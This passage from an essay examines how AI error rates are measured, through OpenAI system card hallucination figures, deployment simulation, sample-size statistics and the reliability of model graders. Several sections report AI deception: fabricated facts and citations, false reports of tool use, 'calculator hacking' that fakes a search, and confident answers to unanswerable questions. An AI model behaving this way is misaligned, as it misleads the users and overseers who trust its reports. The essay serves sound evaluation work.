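In the December card, unlike August's, OpenAI broke the results down by subject. With search on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five domains, including "legal and regulatory" and "financial and tax". This is presumably a share of claims rather than responses, because the overall rate for responses was much higher. Even at 1%, the lawyer's 20-claim memo would have about an 18% chance of containing an error. The prompts also came from ChatGPT users in general, and many were presumably about parking fines or tax returns rather than disputed limitation periods.

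The same card also reports a narrower measure from real traffic, the rate of deception. OpenAI ran automatic monitors over the model's reasoning in large samples of traffic from user tests before release, and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's definition of deception included fabricated facts and citations, false reports about tools, and final answers more confident than the reasoning behind them, but would not include an honest mistake about the law.

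Error rates in some cases are much higher than the average. OpenAI gave the model questions about scientific charts but removed the charts. When the prompt also required a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI said the newer model prioritized the formatting instruction over admitting that it couldn't answer. An accountant who asks for one figure from an attachment that failed to upload could run into a similar problem.

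### Conversations that users had flagged

The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published in March, include no hallucination rate. OpenAI returned to the subject in April in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), using de-identified conversations in which users of its earlier models had flagged a factual error. It said it wanted to focus on cases where errors were harming users' experience, and warned that these conversations were especially prone to hallucination and did not represent production traffic.

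On these conversations, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's claims "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. OpenAI may have meant that the claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, since the literal reading is possible only if no more than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. Responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI attributed this smaller improvement to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. A lawyer who switches to the new model could therefore get a longer memo that is almost as likely to contain a mistake.

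OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports how often a reply contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error that the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses the same two measures and reports substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. It also warns more firmly that error rates in production should be much lower and that nobody should read these results as production rates. The October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes the flagged-conversation test.

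These tests are reasonable for a developer fixing known problems, and OpenAI is clear about their purpose. But users flag only the errors they notice. A lawyer who looks up an invented case and finds nothing might report it, but one whose memo omits the written acknowledgement of the debt probably won't. A test built from flagged errors therefore contains few of the errors that most need outside measurement.

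Comparisons between models can also be biased. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of requests, but only half of the requests they get wrong are the same. If both are tested on the requests that the older model got wrong, the newer one will fail on about half of them and the older one will probably fail again on most, so the newer model will look much better even though their error rates are equal. How much this affects OpenAI's results depends on which models wrote the flagged replies, and OpenAI identifies them only as "our prior models". If they were all older than both of the models being compared, the bias could be small.

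### Astra's changing hallucination rate

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 did give a simple hallucination rate, but the number changed twice in little more than a day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune. The times are Eastern:

| Copy of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
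|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

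A difference of a few percentage points is small for a mathematics score of 97.6% but as large as Astra's entire hallucination rate. Both models' rates fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in the test or its settings than random noise. Astra's error rate was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's in the first and last versions and about a fifth in the middle one.

The Stanford researchers Reuel and Hardy said that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation" of hallucinations and didn't give the number of test items. The difference between 2% and 4.2% would be 11 answers on a test of 500 items and 1,100 answers on a test of 50,000, where it would be much less likely to be due to chance.

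Forlini's article also doesn't specify whether the percentages refer to claims or to responses. If 4.2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a 20-claim memo has a 58% chance of containing at least one error. At 2%, the chance is 33%. If the percentages refer to responses, the chance that a memo contains an error is 4.2% or 2%, at least for memos like the answers in the test.

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch. He wanted developers to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score. OpenAI does some of this in its system cards. The Astra card has a dated change log, where OpenAI explained on September 22 that it had corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

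The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of test. The Astra announcement used each model's highest score at any effort level, and the GPT-5.2 announcement reported a factuality result from maximum effort. For an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content and mental health, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because these account for most use. A hallucination rate from the same settings would be closer to what most users get.

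### Comparing one developer with another

OpenAI's error rates are of little use for choosing between its models and those of Anthropic or Google. The production prompts and flagged conversations come from OpenAI's own users, so other companies can't run the same test. Forlini notes that even when OpenAI lists competitors' scores on shared benchmarks, it usually takes them from published leaderboards. The LongFact and FActScore results were more useful for such comparisons because any developer could repeat those tests.

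Anthropic may be more forthcoming than OpenAI overall. The blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that an Anthropic card has "a lot of things" that an OpenAI card lacks. The remark was about system cards in general, so it doesn't show that Anthropic reports factual errors any better. The AA-Omniscience test is a better starting point than the cards for comparing the factual knowledge of the three companies' models, because all the models are tested on the same questions.

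### Deployment simulation

OpenAI has a method that could produce something much closer to a production error rate before a model's release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it *deployment simulation*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Keep each one up to a user's message and delete everything after it.
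2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for the grader, then count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

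The last step distinguishes this method from an ordinary benchmark, because the developer commits to a number that could prove wrong in real use. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results, but used a version of the method updated after the model's release.

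OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or about 6.7. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimated that with a perfect simulation the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

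Overall, the researchers' simulation predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 about as well as simply assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when rates had changed, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

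The simulation also predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the usual tests 7 times, hardly better than chance. Those tests concern disallowed content, so the result may not carry over to factual errors. But OpenAI's hallucination test also uses prompts on which earlier models had failed, which is a reason to be cautious about using it to predict changes in the production error rate.

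OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. This limit matters more for catastrophic misbehaviour than for errors such as wrong limitation periods, which are presumably far more common.

The more serious limitation for professionals is that OpenAI's tracked categories cover misbehaviour and leave out ordinary mistakes about the law or a drug dose. The closest category is "fabricated facts", and its results are hard to interpret. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported an apparent increase but suspected that its process for removing personal information was producing false positives. In the GPT-5.6 card, it described the overall rate as very low and noted that the model judging this category was known to have lower precision,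 which means that a larger share of the cases it flags are false positives.

OpenAI has also found it difficult to keep checking its forecasts after release. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened in production. It promised to prioritize such comparisons in future system cards.

The sample also left out much professional work. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, which a law firm or bank might buy, and the API, through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. They also excluded temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore omit a lawyer's conversation about an uploaded contract, a clinician's use of a hospital's own software and the work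 of an analyst whose bank forbids data sharing.

OpenAI writes that the method could apply to any property of a model in use, so it should be able to cover ordinary factual errors. OpenAI already had the main tools in 2025, when it ran a grader with web access on replies to representative prompts. Factual errors are also far more common than most of the misbehaviour it now tracks, so measuring them would take fewer conversations. Grading would be the harder part, because it is more difficult to decide whether a limitation period is right in a particular jurisdiction than to spot a disallowed image description.

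Outsiders can use a rougher version of this method. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts missed the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category. A law firm could do something similar with its own past requests, which would match its work much better than WildChat does, but lawyers would have to check the replies.

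## How many checked answers a usable rate requires

When a firm tests a model on its own past requests, the number of replies its lawyers should check depends on how they plan to use the error rate. A hundred checks can show that a tool is very bad, but a lawyer who wants to stop checking filing dates needs thousands, and the tool may change before she finishes them.

### When a check pays for itself

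Suppose the lawyer with the limitation memo spends $60 worth of time checking a filing date, and a wrong date that gets past her costs $50,000. On average, checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the date is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong dates that her check catches, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost of the check. If she catches 90% of wrong dates, checking pays when *p* is above 60/(0.9 × 50,000), or about 1 in 750.

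She doesn't need to know the exact error rate, only which side of 1 in 750 it is on:

| True error rate | Average loss that a check prevents | Net gain per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $900 | $840 |
| 1 in 200 | $225 | $165 |
| 1 in 750 | $60 | $0 |
| 1 in 2,000 | $22.50 | −$37.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $4.50 | −$55.50 |

A needless check wastes at most $60, but skipping the check on a tool that is wrong 1 time in 50 costs $840 on average. So while the tool's error rate is unknown, she needs evidence mainly to justify stopping the checks.

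The threshold also depends on how much an error costs. If a check still costs $60, the threshold is about 1 in 8 when an error costs $500 and 1 in 75,000 when it costs $5 million. A tool that is accurate enough for small claims can therefore be far too inaccurate for large ones.

### What a run of correct answers proves

Say the lawyer checks *n* answers and finds no errors. If errors are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

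(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the *rule of three*, if *n* checked answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, because a tool with a higher rate would give *n* correct answers in a row less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read about complication rates of zero.

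| Correct answers in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Cost at $60 per check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | $6,000 |
| 520 | about 1 in 174 | $31,200 |
| 2,250 | 1 in 750 | $135,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $18 million |

The last row shows roughly how many checked answers are needed to support a claim like that of Pieces, a clinical software company that advertised an error rate of less than 1 in 100,000.

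The second row is the size of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated that a model that fails 1 time in 1,000 is 77% as likely to get through all 520 without a failure as a model that fails 1 time in 2,000. A clean result is therefore little evidence of which failure rate a model has.

A good tool is likely to fail the lawyer's test. If its true error rate is 1 in 1,500, half the highest rate she can accept, it has only a 22% chance of giving 2,250 answers without an error. For an 80% chance, its error rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. She could allow for one error, but the upper bound on the error rate would then be about 4.7/*n* for *n* answers, so she would need to check about 3,560. She should choose the number in advance, because extending the test each time the tool fails gives a bad tool extra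 chances to pass.

The closer a tool's performance is to the required threshold, the more checked answers it takes to show that the tool meets it. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates how many critical cases are needed to show that a medical triage system recognises more than 91% of them. The test needs 145 critical cases if the system really recognises 97%, 365 if it recognises 95%, and 1,535 if it recognises 93%.

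### Measuring a rate and comparing two tools

Once errors turn up, the lawyer can estimate the rate itself. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the uncertainty alongside every test score. For an observed rate *p*, the usual approximation is

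*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For a rate of 5%, the margin of error shrinks to ±1 percentage point at about 1,800 checked answers. Halving that margin takes four times as many, about 7,300. The approximation behind these figures becomes unreliable when there are only a few errors, so anyone measuring a rare failure should use an exact binomial interval, as *KinyaMed* does.

Comparing tools takes even more work. If one tool is wrong 1% of the time and another 2%, a firm must check about 2,300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both tools the same questions, as Miller also recommends, can reduce this number because the difficulty of the questions then affects both tools alike. If half of the better tool's errors are on questions that the other tool also gets wrong, about 1,560 questions are enough.

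Researchers can rarely choose the ideal number of checked answers for a professional test. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises them to calculate the sample size before they start, but notes that the need for human review and the supply of cases, time and money can limit it. The primer also warns that a very small difference can be statistically significant in a large sample. A firm should therefore decide before testing how large a difference would change its choice of tool.

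### Averages that hide a bad subgroup

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 answers about drug doses and finds 20 errors, a rate of 2%. Splitting the answers by patient gives a different picture:

| Patients | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 900 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Children | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. Although the 2% error rate is correct for the hospital as a whole, it is wrong for nearly every clinician there. A paediatrician who relied on it would underestimate her risk by a factor of more than seven.

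A smaller sample could easily miss this. Among 200 random answers, about 20 would concern children, and perhaps three of those would be wrong. With three errors in 20 answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 3% to 38%. To measure the rate to within five percentage points, the hospital needs about 200 answers about children, so it would have to check about 2,000 answers if it samples at random. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example of a researcher who needs 99 cases of one kind and has to label 396 texts to get them, because only a quarter of the texts are of that kind.

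The limitation period in the lawyer's case depends on the jurisdiction. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 750 in each of the 50 US states would take at least 112,500 correct answers. If she also wanted separate rates for four types of document, it would take at least 450,000.

Splitting a small sample many ways also produces false alarms. If a firm divides 1,000 answers equally among 50 jurisdictions and the true error rate is 2% everywhere, about a third of the jurisdictions will still have at least one error in their 20 answers, which makes their apparent error rate 5% or more.

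Errors are sometimes concentrated in a subgroup that nobody would think to check. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models school maths problems with varied names and numbers. The models were almost always right, but their errors clustered on particular values. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Each of the other two models also had a problem in which a single value accounted for most of its failures (81% for one model and 86% for the other). Errors in law and medicine may cluster in similar ways, and splitting the results by jurisdiction or specialty would not necessarily reveal the clusters.

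### Checked answers that resemble one another

All the sample sizes so far assume independent errors. If a lawyer checks 20 claims from one memo, and they all rest on the same reading of the statute, she learns much less than she would from one claim in each of 20 memos. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of checked items in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same group. At *ρ* = 0, every item counts in full. At *ρ* = 1, the items in a group are all right or all wrong, so the whole group counts as one item. The *effective sample size* is the total number of checked items divided by the design effect.

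Miller measured the loss on real tests of Anthropic models. One test, MGSM, has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. The standard error, which sets the width of the confidence interval, was 1.88 times the value calculated by assuming independence. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much precision as about 700 independent ones, and *ρ* was about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same ratio was 3.05, so 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones.

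If errors in the lawyer's memos had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect for 20 claims per memo would be 6.7. Her 2,250 correct claims would count as only about 340 independent ones, and her upper bound on the error rate would be about 1 in 110 instead of 1 in 750. She could get a much lower bound by checking fewer claims in each of more memos. She also can't estimate *ρ* from a run with no errors, so she would have to take a value from another test or guess.

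The same problem affects test sets that look large because they contain many generated variants of a few questions. *KinyaMed* reports this limitation in its own cases, which come from a few seed phrases, and states that its effective sample size is closer to the number of phrases than to the number of cases.

Published intervals are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing, from earlier that year, that the standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

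### Tools that change before the count is finished

A lawyer who checks 25 answers a week needs 90 weeks to check 2,250, and her tool may have changed by then. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 online model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. A lasting shift in these probabilities meant that something in the service had changed. At six of the providers, they detected between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per service per year, which would be about one to four in 90 weeks.

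Many of these changes may not affect a filing date. The method can detect a single small step of extra training, and it doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But it doesn't cover changes a vendor makes to its own product, such as a rewritten prompt or a different search database, and these could matter more.

Users can't easily find out what changed. Abraham and Bucknall reviewed nine companies that offer their own models online in *Silent Updates* (2026). Five document a way to request a fixed version of a model, but only two publish a central list of which version each general model name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. None of the nine gives outsiders enough information to verify that the model they are using is the one the company evaluated. Requesting a fixed version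 only partly solves the problem, because the company can still change the system prompt, the filters or the way it routes requests.

An update can make a tool worse. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a standard measure of scoring agreement, where 1 is perfect, to examine five updates to models that score essays. Agreement clearly changed in four of them. It rose by about 0.03 to 0.06 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by about 0.09 to 0.13 when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A lawyer's tool may therefore be wrong more often after an update than its old error rate suggests.

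Error rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found in the OpenAI data that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Users can also change the rate by rewriting a prompt or choosing a different effort setting, as Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience showed.

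A firm can at least record the date, product version, prompt and settings with each checked answer, so that it knows which results it can combine. After an update, a short test can rule out a very high error rate, since 60 correct answers in a row put the upper bound on that rate at 5%. Showing that an error rate of 1 in 750 had not doubled would take thousands more checked answers.

### One accountant's year

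A hypothetical accountant checks 25 answers a week from a tool that is wrong 1 time in 200, a rate he doesn't know. His costs are the same as the lawyer's, so checking is worth $165 per answer to him after costs. The example assumes that the tool never changes, that its errors are independent and that he catches all of them, although real checks miss some.

After four weeks he has checked 100 answers. There is a 61% chance that he has found no errors, and if so he can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 3%. A tool with an error rate at his threshold of 1 in 750 would have an 88% chance of producing the same result. If he has found one error, his estimate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so he still can't tell whether checking is worthwhile.

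After a year he has checked 1,300 answers and can expect to have found six or seven errors. If he has found six, his estimated error rate is 0.46%, with an interval from about 0.17% to 1.0%, or 1 in 590 to 1 in 100. The whole interval is above his threshold of 1 in 750, so he can now conclude that checking is worthwhile. But there is a 37% chance that he has found five errors or fewer, and then the interval still includes rates below the threshold.

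This case is fairly easy because the true rate is almost four times the threshold. If the tool were wrong only 1 time in 1,500, he would have a 42% chance of a year without errors. Even after such a year, his upper bound would be about 1 in 430, which is too high to show that he could stop checking.

### Pooling and better sampling

The most obvious remedy is for firms to pool their checks. Twenty firms that each checked 25 answers a week would together reach 2,250 in less than five weeks, probably before the next update. But they would need to use the same model version with similar settings, and the pooled rate would be an average across their work rather than a rate for any one firm. Williams and colleagues' weaker forecasts from WildChat suggest that the mix of requests matters.

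Answers from one firm also form a cluster. With about 112 answers per firm, a correlation of only 0.01 gives a design effect of about 2.1, so the firms would need more than twice as many answers. Contracts may be another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or bar certain competitive uses in ways that could discourage outside testing.

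*Stratified sampling* means dividing the answers into groups and choosing how many to check in each. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) builds on a classic rule for this choice, Neyman allocation, which makes each group's share of the checks proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. For an error rate *p*, that standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the hospital example, answers about children get about 35% of the checks, although they make up only 10% of the answers. A thousand checks divided this way measure the overall error rate as precisely as about 1,860 random ones, and they include about 350 answers about children, compared with about 100 in a random thousand.

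The hospital must then weight each group by its true share of the work. Without weights, the estimated error rate would be about 5.6%, nearly three times the real one. The hospital also needs to know roughly which groups are risky beforehand, so stratified sampling can't help with a trap like the 2/7 fraction unless somebody already suspects it.

Automatic grading can make a small number of human checks more informative. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) covers this approach, in which a program scores many answers and people check some of them. The difference between the human and automatic results on the answers that both graded is used to correct the results for the rest. The gain is large only if the program usually agrees with the people. When errors are very rare, the human sample may not include any that the program missed, which leaves little basis for the correction.

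### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three treats the tool as a complete unknown, but the lawyer may have seen tests of similar tools. In Bayesian statistics, she can express such knowledge as a *prior*, a starting estimate that she updates with her own results. Suppose she decides that the earlier tests are worth as much as one error in 200 answers of her own. After *n* correct answers in a row, her expected error rate is

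1/(200 + *n*)

This falls below 1 in 750 after 550 correct answers, far fewer than the 2,250 that the rule of three requires. At that point skipping the check is cheaper on average, but under her prior there is still a 37% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 750. Skipping it may be acceptable if she can absorb an occasional $50,000 loss, but reckless if one would close her practice.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real information in this way. It warns that using a cautious 95% upper bound in a later decision can make that decision worse, and that supposedly neutral priors can give different estimates. After 100 correct answers, for instance, two common ones give expected error rates of about 1% and 0.5%.

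A prior is dangerous when it comes from someone with a product to sell. If the lawyer accepted a vendor's claim of 1 error in 10,000 as her starting estimate, she would not check any answers.

### Forecasting rare failures

Kim and colleagues calculated that estimating an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth as large takes about 10 million random trials. They reduced the number by using the fact that errors are more common with some values than others. Their program tries random versions of a maths problem, records which values appear in the failures and tries those values more often in the next round. It then gives each failure a lower weight according to how much it was oversampled, which removes the bias from the estimate.

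In the best case, this reduced the number of trials by a factor of 156. The typical reduction was by a factor of 2 to 10, and sometimes there was none. The best case depended on asking the model each question 16 times and taking the most common answer. With only four answers per question, the reduction on the same problem nearly disappeared. The method only works if a program can vary the questions and calculate the correct answers. This is easy when the questions are about juggling balls, but very hard when they are about limitation periods.

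*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead directs the effort towards partly written replies that seem likely to end in a failure. It identifies these replies from the model's internal computations, which a law firm using an online product can't see.

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful reply, even if the usual reply was safe. They fitted a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a suitable scale, and extended it to predict the worst case in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for anticipating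 a disaster, but they are too imprecise for a lawyer whose threshold is 1 in 750.

Jones and colleagues assumed that later questions would be of the same kind as the test questions. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed that the forecast can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare but risky kind of question. They also tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

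Factual errors may be even harder to forecast this way. A model that learned an outdated limitation period may get every question about it wrong but show no sign of trouble on other questions, so the error would stay hidden until somebody asked about that period and checked the answer.

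## What happens to a rate when the checking is imperfect

The sample sizes above are calculated as if graders judged every answer correctly. But graders make mistakes, and when a tool is rarely wrong, their mistakes can easily outnumber the tool's.

### False alarms at low error rates

Suppose a program grades 10,000 claims from a legal tool, and 1% of them are wrong. The program catches 90% of the wrong claims (its *sensitivity*) and passes 97% of the correct ones (its *specificity*). It therefore flags 90 of the 100 wrong claims and 297 of the 9,900 correct ones. As a result, the tool appears to be wrong 3.9% of the time, and more than three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

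With true error rate *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the grader reports

observed rate = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

For this grader, the formula gives:

| True error rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 10% | 11.7% | 23% |
| 23% | 23.0% | 10% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 3% |

With this grader, a tool that is wrong 1 time in 1,000 looks almost the same as one that is wrong 1 time in 100, because false alarms inflate low error rates. At high error rates, missed errors outnumber false alarms, so the measured rate is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the error rate at which the two balance, which is about 23% for this grader.

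Real graders can fail many correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades with human grades on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. People marked 28.0% of the answers wrong and the model marked 37.9% wrong, partly because it failed answers that were accurate but lacked detail. The model caught about 97% of the answers that people marked wrong (its sensitivity), but passed only 85% of those they marked right (its specificity). At those rates, it would mark about 16% of a tool's answers wrong when only 1% were.

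### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee and colleagues recommend for model graders:

*p* = (observed rate + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 1%, which is exactly right, but only because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the firm believed the specificity was 98%, it would calculate an error rate of 2.1%. At 96%, it would get −0.15%, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters much less here, since any value from 80% to 100% gives a corrected rate between 0.9% and 1.1%.

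Measuring a specificity of 97% to within one point takes about 1,120 correct answers that people have also graded. Researchers often have far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and estimated its specificity from 94 pairs. The model got 91 of them right, which gives a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%. With an interval that wide, the legal tool's corrected error rate could be anything from zero to 3.6%.

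The correction is also somewhat circular when errors are rare. To measure the grader's specificity, people have to confirm that many answers are correct, and they could count the wrong ones as they go. Estimating a 1% error rate to within a quarter of a percentage point takes about 6,100 direct human checks, while measuring specificity precisely enough for the correction to match that takes about 23,000.

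The correction also assumes that the grader is equally reliable on everything it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one grader's value of *Se* + *Sp* − 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the *Se* and *Sp* measured on one model's answers could make the less accurate model look better, with an interval that seemed to rule out a tie.

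A small difference in specificity can mislead a firm comparing two good tools. Suppose both tools are wrong 1% of the time, but the grader's specificity is 97% on the first tool's answers and 95% on the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer sentences. If the firm uses 97% for both, the corrected error rates are 1% for the first tool and 3.3% for the second.

### How reliable model graders are

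OpenAI's factuality grader agreed with people on 75% of claims, but that figure doesn't show what share of wrong claims it caught or what share of correct claims it wrongly flagged. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a grader with an agreement rate of *r* can misstate a score by up to 1 − *r*, or 25 percentage points in this case. If a grader wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct claims, it would report a 4.5% error rate, the same as GPT-5's published rate, for a model that made no errors.

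The 75% is also hard to apply to GPT-5's ordinary replies. If the grader flagged only 4.5% of a set of claims and people disagreed with it on 25% of them, people must have called at least 20.5% of the claims wrong after the grader had passed them. But OpenAI's review of the disagreements pointed instead to errors that the grader had caught and people had missed. The reviewed claims therefore probably included a much larger share of flagged claims than ordinary replies would, so they are a poor guide to how often the grader wrongly flags claims in ordinary use.

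A model grader can also be far too lenient. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. Each model wrote a judgment in a practice case. The official examining committee graded the judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100:

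| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee's score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave all three models zero for their use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28 points. The two graders were much closer on language and style. The test covered three scripts and used one AI grader, which is now old. The committee also knew that the candidates were models, but prejudice is unlikely to explain most of a gap of 50 points or more, because the committee identified specific mistakes, including citations of articles that don't exist.

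Newer graders still make many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive language models and two specialised classifiers on 5,003 grading decisions from seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, where the grader decides whether a reply to a health question meets a given criterion, the five graders agreed with the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met in the full data set, so a grader that passed everything would probably score about as well.

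Adding a second model as a grader may not help much. When one of the classifiers, Jev, was confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 50%. Larger models from the same companies repeated these errors.

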